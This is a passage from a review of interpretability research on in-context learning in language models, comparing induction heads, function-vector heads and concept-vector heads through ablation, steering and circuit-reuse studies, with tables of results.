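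1. They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. The FV score is its average causal effect on shuffled prompts, the measure that Todd and colleagues used to choose heads for a function vector.
2. They split the tasks. Of 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues, 26 served to compute the FV scores and 11 to test the ablations. They added eight new test tasks, four of them about keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Each of the 19 test tasks had 100 prompts with ten examples.
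3. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, in order of one score or the other, by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. They compared the result with the intact model and with ablating random heads.

Using separate tasks to select and test the heads matters because the FV score measures how much a head helps with a task. If the tasks had been the same, the FV heads would have looked important partly because they happened to suit those tasks. The comparison still isn't quite even, because FV heads are selected by their effect on few-shot prompts, which is similar to the final test, while induction heads are selected by where they attend among random tokens.

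The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score were mostly different heads, with no overlap in seven of the models and 5–15% overlap in the others. FV heads were also slightly deeper in the network. But the two scores were related. The typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction in most models, and the typical induction head ranked about as high for FV score.

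In the first round of ablations, removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy most, and the gap was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. The accuracy curves for FV heads and induction heads converged as the researchers removed more heads.

We would expect this if the two lists increasingly contain the same heads. If FV heads tend to rank in the top tenth for induction, ablating the top tenth by induction score removes many of them. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, but skipped any head in the top 2% for FV score when they ablated induction heads, and any head in the top 2% for induction score when they ablated FV heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, this excludes about 20 heads from each ablation.

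Removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads in models above one billion parameters, but removing FV heads still hurt accuracy substantially. So most of the harm in the first round came from heads that scored high on both measures, and a model that kept its top FV heads could still learn from examples reasonably well. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

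### What the exclusion does and doesn't settle

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies attributed effects to induction heads that actually came from heads that also behave like FV heads. This is plausible for Llama-3-8B, where a few heads had such a large effect. But Yin and Steinhardt didn't test the Foo and Bar patterns, and Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude FV heads from their ablations, so ordinary induction heads may still matter more for those patterns.

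Which mechanism carries few-shot learning may depend on the task. In the Foo and Bar tasks, the answer is always a label that appears in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies what followed it can solve them. But in many of the tasks from Todd and colleagues, the answer is an antonym or a capital, which copying can't produce.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) provides the best example of a task that suits copying, which is recalling a list in order. It measures the probability that, after one item, the model recalls the item that came next in the list, which is almost exactly the induction rule. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probability was 0.98 with no ablation. Ablating 50 induction heads lowered it to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Ablating a single head had little effect, and the difference between induction and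 random heads became clear from ten heads on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also generally more sensitive to losing induction heads than random ones.

Crosbie and Shutova ran another experiment that may seem to answer the objection about overlap. They left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier in the prompt. If the heads work by induction, this should do about as much damage as removing them. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads cut accuracy on repeated pairs to 65.3%, while removing the heads cut it to 59.7%. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% cut accuracy to 61.2%, while removing the heads cut it to 72.5%.

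However, this experiment can't separate the two mechanisms. In a prompt where each example ends with a colon and a label, the tokens that followed earlier colons are the labels. Blocking the induction pattern at the last colon therefore stops a head from reading the labels, and FV heads need to read them too. The experiment shows that these heads contribute by reading the labels, but not whether they then copy a label or carry information about the task.

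Whether the two mechanisms are distinct also depends on what counts as induction. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that do induction over roles in Llama3-70B were essentially the FV heads. These heads perform induction under a broad definition, but not under the one Yin and Steinhardt used, because they score low on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt's result is best read as showing that literal token copying contributes little to these few-shot tasks in the larger models they tested. Two of the four tests of generality therefore give different results for the heads that are best at copying random tokens. These heads work on content that never occurred in training, but few-shot performance depends much more on other heads.

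### Why the two measures disagree

The induction-head hypothesis rested on Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, the change in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, not on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt call this score the token-loss difference and flip its sign, so that a larger number means more benefit from context. They repeated the ablations with this measure on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap shrank as the models grew. In the same models, removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

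A more recent experiment helps to explain why. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports how much each ablation raises the loss at every position in a text. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing FV heads mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Subtracting one position from another cancels any damage that is the same at both. Here is an example with made-up losses:

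| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without FV heads | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.02 | 2.72 | 0.30 |

The model without FV heads performs worst of the three at both positions, but its token-loss difference is the same as the intact model's. The measure reflects abilities that become more useful as the text gets longer, such as copying, because a longer text contains more names and phrases that can be repeated.

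Much of the evidence from Olsson and colleagues can therefore still be valid for how models use earlier text, but it gives little support to a claim about few-shot learning. Anyone who cites induction heads as the explanation of in-context learning has to say whether they mean using earlier text in general or learning a task from a few examples.

### Do the findings replicate?

The closest replication is also in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). The researchers trained three models of roughly three billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary transformer, a model that grew during training by copying its own layers, and a looped model, which runs the same block of layers more than once. They ablated heads with the same exclusions as Yin and Steinhardt and measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks.

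In all three models, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. In those two models, induction heads also became more important than FV heads for predicting later tokens, while FV heads remained more important in the ordinary model. The balance between the mechanisms therefore depends partly on how the model is built, though some of the difference could be chance because each model was trained only once.

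Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. They tested the models on 19 tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues. In the models trained only on natural text, the average score changed as follows, relative to the intact model:

| Model size | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
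|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

The researchers didn't exclude FV heads from removal, so these losses match Yin and Steinhardt's first round of experiments and can't contradict the second, even though the losses appear to support induction heads. The gain from removing random heads in the smallest model also suggests that the results are very noisy.

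The other half of the study is about whether more induction makes a model better at few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz mixed short snippets of repeated random tokens into the training data. In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not improve consistently. At one billion parameters, the models trained on natural text alone did best on the 19 tasks. The models trained with snippets also lost less performance when the researchers removed their induction heads, perhaps because several heads had learned to do the same thing.

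There is less evidence for larger models. According to Crosbie and Shutova, Bansal et al. (2023) found some overlap in OPT-66B between the heads that matter for few-shot tasks and the heads with high prefix-matching scores, but did not ablate induction heads as a group. The largest models in which Yin and Steinhardt separated the two kinds of head have about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Their finding that FV heads matter more with scale covers only models in that range. They also found no clear trend in FV scores, which were very low in Llama 2 7B, so it is unclear why the gap in importance between the two kinds of head grows.

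### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined how the two kinds of head develop, using eight snapshots from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, in the phase change described earlier, and FV heads appeared around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then stayed level or fell slightly, while FV scores kept rising slowly until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads formed and kept improving throughout training.

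Many heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their FV scores rose. The heads that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout training, so there was no sign of movement in the other direction.

They offer two conjectures to explain this. Neither is an established result.

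The first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. Under this conjecture, a model learns the simple copying rule first, and some heads then develop the more complex mechanism, which works better on few-shot tasks and takes over. This fits the order in which the heads appear, the deeper position of FV heads and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from a finished model. The conjecture doesn't explain why some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form.

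The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, a head keeps doing induction, but its induction score falls because its attention now serves several purposes. This would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated. But it also suggests that FV heads without any induction behaviour should matter less, and removing those heads still hurt few-shot learning a lot.

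The first conjecture fits the ablations better, but the one-way pattern is weaker evidence for it than it looks. FV heads appeared late, so no head could start as an FV head and become an induction head in the early phase when most induction heads form. The FV score may also be low early on because it measures the gain in the probability of the right answer, and a head can't bring out an answer the model hasn't yet learned, such as a country's capital or a word's antonym. If induction were the bottleneck, the snippets that Sabry and Belz added to encourage it early should have helped. That they didn't is mild evidence against a strong form of the conjecture, although Sabry and Belz examined only the final models.

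If true, the conjecture would matter for the heuristic account, because it would mean that training can turn one general mechanism into another, more abstract one, rather than only adding new rules alongside old ones.

### Heads that work against the right answer

All of these ablations measure the net effect of removing a group of heads, which can be misleading if heads in the group have opposing effects. A June 2026 study found such effects among candidate FV heads.

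*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* covers Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four examples, each pairing two digits with the label A or B, and the model had to infer the rule. In one family of rules, A could mean, for example, that the digits add up to more than 7. In the other, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number. The author shortlisted heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. The author then used pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules to test whether each head's output pushed the model towards the right label (a writer) or away from it (a canceller).

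The author then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts and measured the change in the model's preference for the right label:

preference = log P(right label) − log P(wrong label)

The table gives the results for the first family of rules.

| Model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
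| Pythia 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |

Removing both groups from the smallest model had no average effect on this preference, although each group had a clear effect on its own. Someone who ablated all 14 heads together and looked only at this measure would wrongly conclude that they do nothing. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy in all three models and both families of rules, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia 410M, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%. There were only two possible labels, so at these accuracies the models had barely picked up the rules. Cancellers may matter less on tasks that a model does well.

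Comparing induction heads with FV heads is complicated because a small effect from removing a group of heads doesn't prove that the group is inactive. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing non-FV induction heads was no worse than removing random heads, but some of the induction heads could have been helping while others were hurting.

Second, a head's role depends on the task. The cancellers that the author found in Pythia 410M with the first family of rules supported the right answer on antonyms, where removing them lowered its logit by 1.56. An average over 19 tasks can hide such reversals.

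Third, the result can depend on how a head is removed. In Pythia 1B, on the second family of rules, setting the writers to zero cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing their outputs with averages raised it to 63.4%. Yin and Steinhardt's main result did hold when they used zeros and when they used the outputs of other heads, so their conclusion doesn't depend on this choice.

It isn't clear how many of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed are cancellers. The usual ranking by causal effect should leave out most cancellers, whereas the June 2026 study deliberately included heads that push in either direction. That study did not compare the two methods' selections on the same prompts.

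## Does a function vector represent the task itself, whatever the format?

Ablation shows that models rely on FV heads when they learn a task from examples, but it doesn't show what those heads write into the residual stream. They might write a representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite", which stays the same however the prompt presents the task. Or they might write something narrower, such as "an English word with the opposite meaning comes next".

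A function vector that works in a new format may still depend on the format it was extracted from. A vector is causal if adding it makes the model do the task, and invariant if the model forms the same vector whenever the task is the same. Todd and colleagues showed that their vectors are causal even in ordinary sentences. But a model could form one antonym vector for lists of word pairs and an unrelated one for multiple-choice questions, and both could produce antonyms in a new prompt. Testing invariance means extracting vectors from prompts in different formats and comparing them.

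### One relation, three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson made this comparison in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They tested seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple" to "fruit"), causes and effects ("rain" to "wet"), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each came in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French, and English multiple choice with four options. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. They ranked heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but over all three formats, and calculated a separate function vector for every prompt.

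In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by prompt format rather than by relation. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (a similarity close to zero) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. If a function vector represented only the relation, any two antonym prompts would give similar vectors, whatever their format.

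One objection is that multiple choice is a different task, since the model has to compare options and pick a letter. Opiełka and colleagues therefore tried multiple-choice prompts that ask for the word instead of the letter, and the vectors still clustered by format. They also looked at the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. Within multiple choice, these heads' outputs clustered by relation, so they distinguish antonyms from plurals. But the antonym outputs were again nearly orthogonal to those from open-ended prompts. The heads seem to represent "antonym in multiple choice" rather than "antonym", though the researchers acknowledge that the heads could still hold a shared representation in a form that cosine similarity can't detect.

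### Choosing heads by what they represent

The ranking by causal effect looks for heads that change the answer, so it could miss heads that represent the relation in the same way everywhere. To find those, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It compares two tables, one of how similar a head's outputs are for each pair of prompts, and one that contains 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 if they don't:

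concept score of a head = rank correlation between [similarity of its outputs on prompts i and j] and [1 if i and j share a relation, otherwise 0], over all pairs

With 1,050 prompts there are 550,725 pairs. A made-up case with four prompts and two heads shows how the score works:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
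| Plural open-ended, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Head A, which groups prompts by relation, scores 1, while head B, which groups them by format, scores −0.5. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. These heads, called CV heads, are different from the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found, which copy whole words.

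The CV heads sit in similar layers to the FV heads, but they are mostly different heads. The table shows how many heads the two rankings share:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is clear at the top of the rankings and weaker further down. The longer lists overlap more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 100 heads would share about ten in Llama 3.1 8B and two in Llama 3.1 70B. Concept vectors also retain some information about format. Their average similarity within a format type was 0.55, lower than the function vectors' 0.90 but well above zero.

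### The "salty" test

To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that demonstrate two tasks. Three examples show one relation, such as antonyms, and two show translation from English into French. Without intervention, a model tends to continue translating. The researchers added a vector for the other relation at the last token and measured how much more likely the right answer became, using 100 prompts per relation.

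For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave 49% probability to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with an antonym vector, in percentage points.

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| French, open-ended | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
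| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The function vector worked slightly better than the concept vector when both came from English word pairs like those in the test prompt. The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French opposites ("su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux"), and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made it output an opening bracket. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time.

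The other relations and models mostly followed this pattern, although function vectors sometimes stayed effective for particular relations. Function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched, while concept vectors gave smaller but steadier gains when they didn't. With concept vectors, the model's next-token predictions also varied less with the format of the source prompts. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the likelihood of a French translation almost as much as those from French prompts did, so function vectors seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language".

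It's debatable whether language is a matter of format. Giving the French opposite of a French word is arguably a different task from giving the English opposite of an English word, and on that view it isn't an error for a vector to reproduce the French task. Reproducing the bracket is harder to defend, since nobody would count it as part of the relation. With a concept vector, the prompt seems to determine the language of the answer. In a version of the test with Spanish word pairs, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give the Spanish antonym.

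Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, but they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Function vectors can start a task without examples, but they depend on the format. The researchers also chose the number of heads and the strength of each concept vector to get the best results, and the best strengths were ten or fifteen times the vector's natural size.

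### Whether the invariant heads do any work

Opiełka and colleagues also patched the outputs of individual heads from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. This again picked out FV heads and never a top CV head. Patching the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. So FV heads can help across formats even though their outputs look unrelated. Patching into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, at most 0.02.

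The study offers two possible explanations for CV heads. They might detect the relation, leaving FV heads to carry it out, or they might be a backup circuit that does nothing while the main one works. The study didn't test how the two sets of heads interact, and it may have missed heads that represent only one relation because it scored heads on all seven relations together.

A September 2026 follow-up, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues), makes it less likely that CV heads are an idle backup. It tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The study set heads' outputs to zero in order of causal effect or concept score, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. The extra loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for FV heads, with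 12.5% of all heads removed, and at 20.7 points for CV heads, with 19.5% removed. Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, removing CV heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads in all 17 models.

But 19.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B is about 1,000, and lists that long probably share many heads. Yin and Steinhardt had the same problem with induction heads. Pinier and colleagues' study covers eight patterns with three examples per prompt, and they note that they need controls from the same layers to separate a head's role from its position.

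### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also state a task without giving examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They needed prompts without task information, like the shuffled examples that Todd and colleagues used, so they replaced the instruction with ordinary text, an instruction for another task, or random tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction.

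Vectors extracted from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different attention heads than vectors extracted from examples. The two kinds of prompt shared seven of their top 20 heads in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The instruction vectors worked much better in models further trained to follow instructions, while the example vectors worked in base models too.

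Adding both vectors together usually beat adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the model's activations. Davidson and colleagues tested about 50 simple tasks on small models and added the vectors at a fixed depth. They note that they didn't find a common representation with this method, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

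### Rewording, and reading a vector as words

Changing only the wording does much less harm. Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using eight wordings per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" for antonyms. Each vector was the average residual stream on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them, so it resembles the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues more than a sum of selected heads' outputs.

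In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were right 73.8% of the time on the wording they came from and 74.4% on other wordings. For translation into Spanish, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. In every model, vectors transferred between styles, such as from a question to a line of code, at least as well as within a style. The similarity of two vectors also barely predicted transfer. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. Two vectors that point in different directions may therefore still have the same effect, which is a reason for caution about the nearly orthogonal vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. The "salty" test is better evidence of format dependence because it measures what the vectors do.

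Nadaf's test is easy, though, because every wording names the task and leaves only the answer open. The vectors still raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points over the same prompts without them, but this doesn't show that the vectors transfer to prompts that contain no information about the task.

Nadaf mainly studied whether the answers can be decoded from the residual stream before the model gives them, using the logit lens, which converts the stream after every layer into logits as the model normally does only at the end. Nadaf expected to find cases where the answer could be decoded but steering failed. Steering counted as a success if accuracy was above 10%, and decoding did if the right token was among the ten most likely for more than 10% of questions at the best layer. Of 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, ten passed only steering, three passed only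 decoding, and one passed neither.

In the most striking case, a vector made the base Llama model name the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of questions. To check whether the answers were present in a more complicated form, Nadaf trained a small neural network to read them. It recovered the answers in five of the ten cases. A case counted as a success only if the network beat a copy trained on randomly reassigned answers. This ruled out apparent successes on the colours of objects, where the copy did equally well by guessing the few common colours.

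Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. After steering, the lens still gave the right capital for at most 7.8% of questions at any layer. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's actual prediction, so the model must usually have written something else before the capital. Nadaf also claims that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model, which can't be true of the three cases that passed only decoding.

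The vectors were even harder to read. Some reached more than 90% accuracy, yet converting them into tokens gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber", whereas the capital-city vector from Todd and colleagues had produced names of capitals. Nadaf concludes that the vectors hold instructions for later layers rather than answers, which fits Todd and colleagues' finding that vectors had less effect when added late in the model. Someone monitoring a model by converting its activations into words could therefore miss a vector that is steering it. The study covers short answers, mid-sized models and one way of extracting vectors.

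### Negation

Unlike the tasks so far, where the answer depends on a single word or a simple pattern, negation depends on the structure of the sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten examples of one of two tasks, using sentences from reviews. One task was to find the negating word, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The researchers asked for the scope in four output formats.

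| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope: write it out | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope: put it in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope: give its last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Scope: mark each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

The simple rule always gives "not" as the answer in the first task. For scope, it selects everything from the negating word onwards, or the last word of the sentence. The models' performance on scope depended heavily on the answer format, so they hadn't learned scope separately from that format.

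The researchers then added function vectors to prompts without examples and tested them on questions that the model had answered correctly with examples. Vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, as high as vectors for antonyms. Function vectors for scope reached between 0% and 50%, and task vectors did better.

The success is weak evidence because neither model beat the rule of always answering "not", so a vector that simply made "not" more likely could have done well. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have failed on scope either because they find it hard to recognise a task of extracting several words or because they don't grasp scope from examples. The tests covered only "not", "no" and "n't", always with the scope after the negating word, and the reviews may have been in the models' training data.

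### Moving an operation between sets of symbols

A stricter test is whether a model uses the same internal mechanism to perform an operation on different kinds of symbols. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. The operations were "next" and "previous", which wrap around at the ends, and "mirror", which swaps the first item with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

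For each symbol x in one set, Shan recorded the residual stream under operation A and under operation B, and added the difference to the stream for a symbol y in another set, five places further along:

patched stream(y) = stream(A, y) + [stream(B, x) − stream(A, x)]

Take the number 3, and let A be "next" and B "previous". The matching symbol is the letter i, five places after d. Adding the difference between "previous of 3" and "next of 3" should turn the model's answer for i from j into h. With M for the log-probability of B's answer minus that of A's answer, the score is the share of the full change that the patch achieves:

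recovery = [M(patched) − M(under A)] / [M(under B) − M(under A)]

Unlike a function vector, this difference is computed separately for each symbol. Shan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, before seeing the final data, fixed 36 candidates, one for each combination of prompt wording, pair of sets and change of operation. Each candidate had to succeed in two separate rounds and beat both random vectors of the same length and the difference for a wrong operation.

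Five candidates passed the first round and three passed the second, but only one passed both. It was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in the most explicit wording. It recovered 0.55, which was 0.52 more than random vectors. The difference for a wrong operation recovered about 0.29, so only about half of the effect was specific to the right operation. That specific part was much larger in one direction between numbers and letters (0.37) than in the other (0.16).

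Only one of the 36 candidates succeeded, but most of the others can't be counted as failures to transfer, because the model didn't do the underlying tasks accurately enough for them to reach the causal test. Only 12 qualified in the first round and six in the second, and two of the five that passed the first round didn't qualify for the second. A rerun with different software gave the same results, but it used the same model and inputs. Shan limits the claim to one wording of one operation in one model, and says that the result doesn't show transfer across symbolic domains in general.

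### Where transfer holds

The positive results from Todd and colleagues are compatible with the negative ones from *Causality ≠ Invariance* because the two studies changed different things. The 20 alternative layouts that Todd and colleagues tried changed the punctuation and labels around an open-ended question, but the answer was still a word in the expected language. Vectors fail mainly when the form of the answer changes, which makes sense if FV heads act at the last token to prepare what comes next, including the language and shape of the answer as well as the relation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) similarly found that function vectors tended to work only when taken from the colon just before an answer, not from other tokens in the prompt. It also could not get them to work on zero-shot prompts in Google's Gemma 3 models.

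*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors extracted in one language steered emotion detection in several others. A model may be less likely to use the wrong language when choosing from a set of emotions than when producing an antonym, but nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

| What changes between extraction and use | Does the vector still work? |
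|---|---|
| Wording or layout, with an open-ended answer | Yes for most simple tasks, with large differences between tasks |
| Language | Yes for emotion detection; antonym vectors bring their own language with them |
| Multiple choice to open-ended | Mostly no for function vectors; concept vectors work if the prompt already shows the relation |
| Prompts with examples to prompts with none, for the scope of a negation | Poorly |
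| The symbols an operation applies to | One case, in one model, with a separate vector for each symbol |

On this evidence, a function vector works across inputs and wordings but is usually specific to a kind of answer, so it is narrower than an abstract idea of "opposite". CV heads seem to hold something closer to the abstract idea, but adding this representation to a prompt that doesn't already show the relation has little effect.

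## Are the same components reused across different tasks?

A function vector is usually tied to one kind of answer, but the components that produce it may still be used in many tasks. To find out, researchers compare the circuits a model uses for different tasks. If every task had its own circuit, the strong heuristic account would look right, and mapping one circuit would reveal little about the rest of the model.

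### Two tasks, one circuit

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the indirect-object task described earlier, the model has to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

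Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the indirect-object task in the smallest GPT-2 in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the medium-sized model. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
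2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and raise its logit. A "negative mover" head attends to "John" and lowers its logit.

The coloured-objects circuit starts and ends in nearly the same way. The early heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and the mover heads copy a colour to the output. But in the middle, "content gatherer" heads carry the words "color" and "pencil" from the question to the final position, which directs the mover heads to the right colour.

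The two circuits had 25 heads in common. Four heads appeared only in the indirect-object circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three only in the other one (the content gatherers):

overlap = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 78%

Two random sets of this size would share about two heads. Merullo and colleagues note, however, that in the smallest GPT-2, the circuit for a greater-than task shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit.

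### Testing whether the heads do the same job

A head could belong to both circuits and do something different in each. Merullo and colleagues tested this by trying to repair the coloured-objects circuit. GPT2-Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it named the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help the mover heads select the right one.

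The researchers therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, as their role in the indirect-object circuit would require.

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. But the gain in accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

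The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled. The indirect-object circuit predicts this, so the link between the two kinds of head seems to work whether the candidates are names or colours. However, both tasks involve choosing a word from the prompt, and Merullo and colleagues picked them because they expected the model to process them similarly.

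### The specificity problem

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that a component may appear in two circuits only because the model needs it for everything. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

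For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made this list in at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers and another from single MLP neurons, and then measured two properties. Consistency is the share of an example's own top components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the damage from ablating different circuits:

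specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

Suppose, for example, that removing the addition circuit costs 60 percentage points on addition, and removing each of the other five circuits costs 58 on average. The gap is then only 2 points, and the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition. Li and Subramani found the following with two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP:

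| Circuits built from | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

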